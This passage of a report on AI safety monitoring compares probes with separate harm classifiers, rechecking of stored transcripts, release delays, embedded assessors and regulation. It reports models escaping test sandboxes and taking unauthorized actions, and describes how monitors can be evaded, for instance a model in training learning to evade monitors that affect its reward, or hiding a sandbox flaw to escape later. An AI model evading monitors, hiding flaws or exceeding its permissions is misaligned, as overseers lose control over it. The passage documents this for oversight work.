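Probes also reuse the production model's computation, but without prompting it for a judgment. In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues compared several of these methods with separate classifiers, using models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. They trained every classifier on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. They then tested the classifiers on roughly 6,500 new harmful prompts, including 2,500 that human attackers had used successfully against another model, and on harmless prompts that often looked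 suspicious.

| Method | Assumed extra cost | Separate classifiers with similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of the whole prompt | 0.1% | None: worse than a classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Production model with its final layer retrained | 4.25% | The one costing 25% |

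The compute figures are shares of the production model's compute, and some are illustrative because Anthropic keeps details of its models secret. Accuracy here means recall averaged over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, with extra weight on the low rates a company would need in practice.

The moving average explains most of the difference between the two cheapest probes. Let s be the probe's score for the latest token, between 0 and 1. After each token, the running score becomes

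new score = 0.5 × s + 0.5 × old score,

and the prompt receives the highest running score reached at any point. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which four in a row score 0.9 and the rest score 0. A plain average of the scores is 0.0036, so the danger disappears in the length of the prompt. The running score reaches 0.84 by the fourth dangerous token.

A language model processes text through many layers. For the retrained final layer, the researchers copied the last one and trained the copy to classify prompts, leaving the original model's answers to users unchanged. The copy did slightly better than the separate classifier with 25% overhead, apparently because it could use the larger model's processing of the prompt. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear further gain.

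These methods make it hard to keep using an old check on a new model. A probe is essentially a list of weights, one for each number in a particular model's activations. Those numbers have different meanings in a new model, so the old probe stops working and the developer has to train another. By contrast, a separate text classifier from 2024 will accept text from a 2026 model with no sign that the classifier is out of date. But a developer can still train a new probe on two-year-old examples and get one that matches the new model but misses new kinds of attack.

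Cunningham and colleagues considered training the production model itself to classify harm, as Anthropic later did with self-assessment. They saw that this could have side effects on the model's other abilities, would prevent engineers from fixing the classifier separately, and would further complicate an already complicated training process. Anthropic's decision to train only on the assessment text addresses part of the risk of side effects. If the classifier is a probe or copied layer instead, the company can replace it between releases without changing the model that customers use.

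The 2025 study tested only prompts about biological weapons and included no direct attacks on the probes. The researchers warned that under direct attack, probes might be less robust than separate classifiers, partly because probes sit inside the model the attacker is manipulating. Later red-teaming was encouraging, but it tested a probe together with a stronger classifier, so it can't show how a probe would perform alone.

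By 2026, probes had moved from research to monitoring real traffic. Anthropic uses them in its newer Constitutional Classifiers and in Claude Code's auto mode. Probes need little compute, which mainly helps coverage because developers have much less reason to leave traffic unchecked. This does little to widen scope, since a probe learns the categories in its training data, whereas self-assessment recognised some harms that Anthropic had deliberately left out.

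### Rechecking old records

A company can also run a newer model over its stored records, as Anthropic did with its evaluation transcripts and the contractors' conversations. Rechecking can make up for a lag in age, capability or coverage, though only after any harm has happened. It can make up for a lag in scope if the new monitor looks for a harm that nobody had thought of before. How much a company can recheck depends on how long it keeps its records. Let R be the retention period and T the time between upgrades of the monitor. If traffic is steady, the new monitor can recheck

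R ÷ T

of the traffic since the last upgrade, up to a maximum of 1. With upgrades every 180 days and a retention period of 30 days, it can recheck a sixth. Anthropic found the earliest break-in about seven months after it happened, so a company that deleted such transcripts after six months would have found nothing.

Monitoring can require only modest computing power if a lightweight filter runs first. In Anthropic's search of its transcripts, the filter sent only about 2% to Claude for close reading. The privacy risk depends on whose records are monitored. A transcript of an agent attacking a practice target usually contains nothing personal, but customers' conversations may include medical problems, legal disputes or trade secrets. Thieves can steal stored conversations, and courts can demand them.

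Some business customers use Claude on terms that prevent Anthropic from retaining their conversations. Anthropic cannot recheck these conversations later, and may not notice misuse that someone has spread over many innocent-looking requests. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports that a product meant to address this, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November 2026. It checks for misuse across many requests by these customers while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

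This arrangement should work well when the customer is honest and the person misusing Claude is an employee or someone who has stolen an employee's password. It is weaker when the customer is misusing Claude, because the customer may control the evidence. As another compromise, a company could keep short self-assessments for longer than the conversations they describe. It could then notice an account that is flagged month after month, but a newer model would have no conversations to reassess.

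Old records also provide realistic tests for new monitors. OpenAI ran its auto-review system, which checks agents' actions, on transcripts from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. A company could repeat such a test each time it changed its monitor to check that the new version still caught the old attacks. The test would not show whether the monitor would catch new attacks that a more capable model might find.

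Keeping records does not ensure that anyone will recheck them. Anthropic searched its evaluation transcripts only after an accident at a competitor. A company could make rechecking routine by running every new monitor on the previous few months of records before it replaces the old one.

### Holding a model back until its checks are ready

The most direct way to keep checks from falling behind is to delay the model. Suppose a company releases a model every 20 weeks and needs eight weeks after the model is finished to build and test its monitor. If it releases each model at once, customers use the latest model with an unfinished monitor for 8 of every 20 weeks, or 40% of the time. If it waits for h weeks before each release, the share falls to

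(8 − h) ÷ 20,

which is 25% for a three-week delay and zero for an eight-week one. Delay addresses any kind of lag that the company knows about and can fix in the time available.

OpenAI delayed its Astra model in this way. It concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. This meant that, with the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra found two such flaws in testing and combined them.

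The framework requires stronger safeguards for a model at that level during development and before release. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested those safeguards. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks". OpenAI then gave the model to a small group that included the US government, and planned to watch how it performed there before offering it more widely.

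Anthropic held back testing and training as well as releases. After its break-ins came to light, it paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own, until it had built a classifier that could stop an escape in real time. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and built a similar classifier for that. The training classifier needed a change because a model in training can learn to evade any monitor that affects its reward. By the end of August most of this training had resumed, but some environments still needed human review and others needed a newer version of the classifier.

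*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. This goes further than delaying one model. But stopping general release doesn't by itself stop staff from using new models, and the incidents of 2026 happened mainly in internal use and testing. Whether the pause reduces the risk of similar incidents depends on what Anthropic does with its unreleased models.

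Both companies also changed their rules in August so that some checks would apply without a fresh decision each time.

| Change | What it addresses | What happens when a new model arrives |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations | Coverage | The rule applies to any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| For Astra-class models, OpenAI extends this to all other use with tools | Coverage | The rule applies to any model in that class |
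| OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | Slow response to alerts | The deadline stays the same |
| Anthropic's new classifier blocks escapes from test environments and alerts a person | Scope | The classifier needs testing against the new model |
| Anthropic asks outside testers to let a model try to break out of its sandbox before the real test | Capability | The new model tests its own sandbox |

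OpenAI's monitoring rule is the closest thing to an automatic update. A more capable model triggers wider monitoring, so nobody has to remember to extend it. However, the rule as OpenAI describes it specifies where a monitor must run but not how capable it must be, so a company could comply by running an old monitor on everything.

The last row of the table applies the principle behind self-assessment to a sandbox. A sandbox that held an earlier model may not hold a stronger one, so the stronger model first looks for weaknesses in it, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. If the model escapes, it is supposed to stop and report. The weakness is the same as before, since the model could hide a flaw and use it to escape later.

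Anthropic also asks testers to use a continuous monitor that has been given the scope of the exercise, and to end any run that goes outside it. Its existing monitors did badly on the summer's incidents partly because they had no information about which targets were real, and providing the scope addresses that. Testers should also confirm beforehand that each task is solvable, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for other ways to succeed.

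These changes require extra computing, as Fortune (2026) reports, and interrupt other work. OpenAI kept many workloads related to Astra or cybersecurity paused until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring and stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its usual work.

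That effort also shows the main limit of holding work back, which is that the extra time only helps a company finish the checks it already knows it needs. Anthropic gave security priority over everything else for months and still, by its own account, overlooked its evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

A company also decides for itself when its checks are good enough. OpenAI wrote that it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard set by its own framework. In August it announced that it would rewrite the framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that in July OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for the framework. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) observes that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down but did not stop.

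### Assessors inside the companies

Outside evaluators could judge independently of the company. In autumn 2026, Anthropic committed to giving evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the evaluators have started work. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), six METR staff members have this access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

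OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI says that each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but that the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

People with this access could find out what published figures don't show, such as which model each monitor runs on, how much it reads and how many test attacks reach a person. The GovAI study described earlier called for companies to publish much of this information. An assessor who is present when a new model goes into use can also ask whether anyone has retested the old monitor on it. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's pipeline and found weaknesses that the company then fixed, so this kind of work can improve the checks.

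Before its embedded assessors started, Anthropic tried a quicker kind of review. According to The Next Web, the company gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft of Anthropic's August risk report left out or misrepresented anything. The model took 24 minutes, and its response began with its conflict of interest. Anthropic could run a review that fast on every draft, but it has the same weakness as self-assessment, because Mythos 5 was one of the models whose risks the report assessed.

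Assessors depend on the company's cooperation, and the agreements don't give them the power to stop a release or order a new monitor. Publication delays can also make their findings out of date. If a report on a monitor appears three months late and the company has since released another model, readers learn only how well the old monitor worked on the old model.

### Company frameworks

A company's safety framework could require new checks for each new model, as the Critical threshold did for Astra. But a company can change the framework as easily as the checks. Anthropic put three versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision lets a company correct outdated rules, but it also makes the rules easier to weaken.

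In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that this version of the policy leaves "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about decisions to release models. Anthropic has to argue that a release is safe, and Anthropic also decides whether the argument is good enough. Mowshowitz thinks a company can always convince itself if the release matters enough to it.

The policy has been more useful for testing and reporting. Anthropic's August risk report describes in detail its internal monitors and how it evaluates them. The company also met one of its public targets early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that by 6 October 2026 it had an internal method that matched its bug bounty participants at finding jailbreaks. Anthropic built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers between April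 and September.

Automated red-teaming could help with the slow, repeated testing that delays replacement classifiers. Once the system exists, a company can run it against every new classifier, and against the old one whenever the production model changes. It can also improve as the models that run it improve. But the goal covered only classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic judged the result itself.

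### Existing law and the bills before Congress

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also report certain serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

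The law requires a company to report when its production model changes, but lets the company decide what its monitors should be able to do. A company could describe its monitoring accurately, keep the same monitor through several releases and still comply. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't specify how new or capable a monitor must be either.

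In the essay, Amodei proposes going further, through legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to pace the whole field. Testing and auditing would address the lag most directly if auditors had to test the safety checks as well as the models. Speed limits would help indirectly, because monitors fall behind less quickly when models improve more slowly.

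Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company released an advanced model. If the regulator asked for recent test results for the monitors as well as the model, a company would have to retest its monitors before each release. Rules that apply only at release would not cover the months before it, when only staff use the model.

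The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability would give companies a stronger financial reason to buy monitors that mainly protect other people. It would also let them choose which kind of check to use, which helps when the best methods change every few months.

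Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If companies put out a major release every six months, they would have replaced their production models three times by then.
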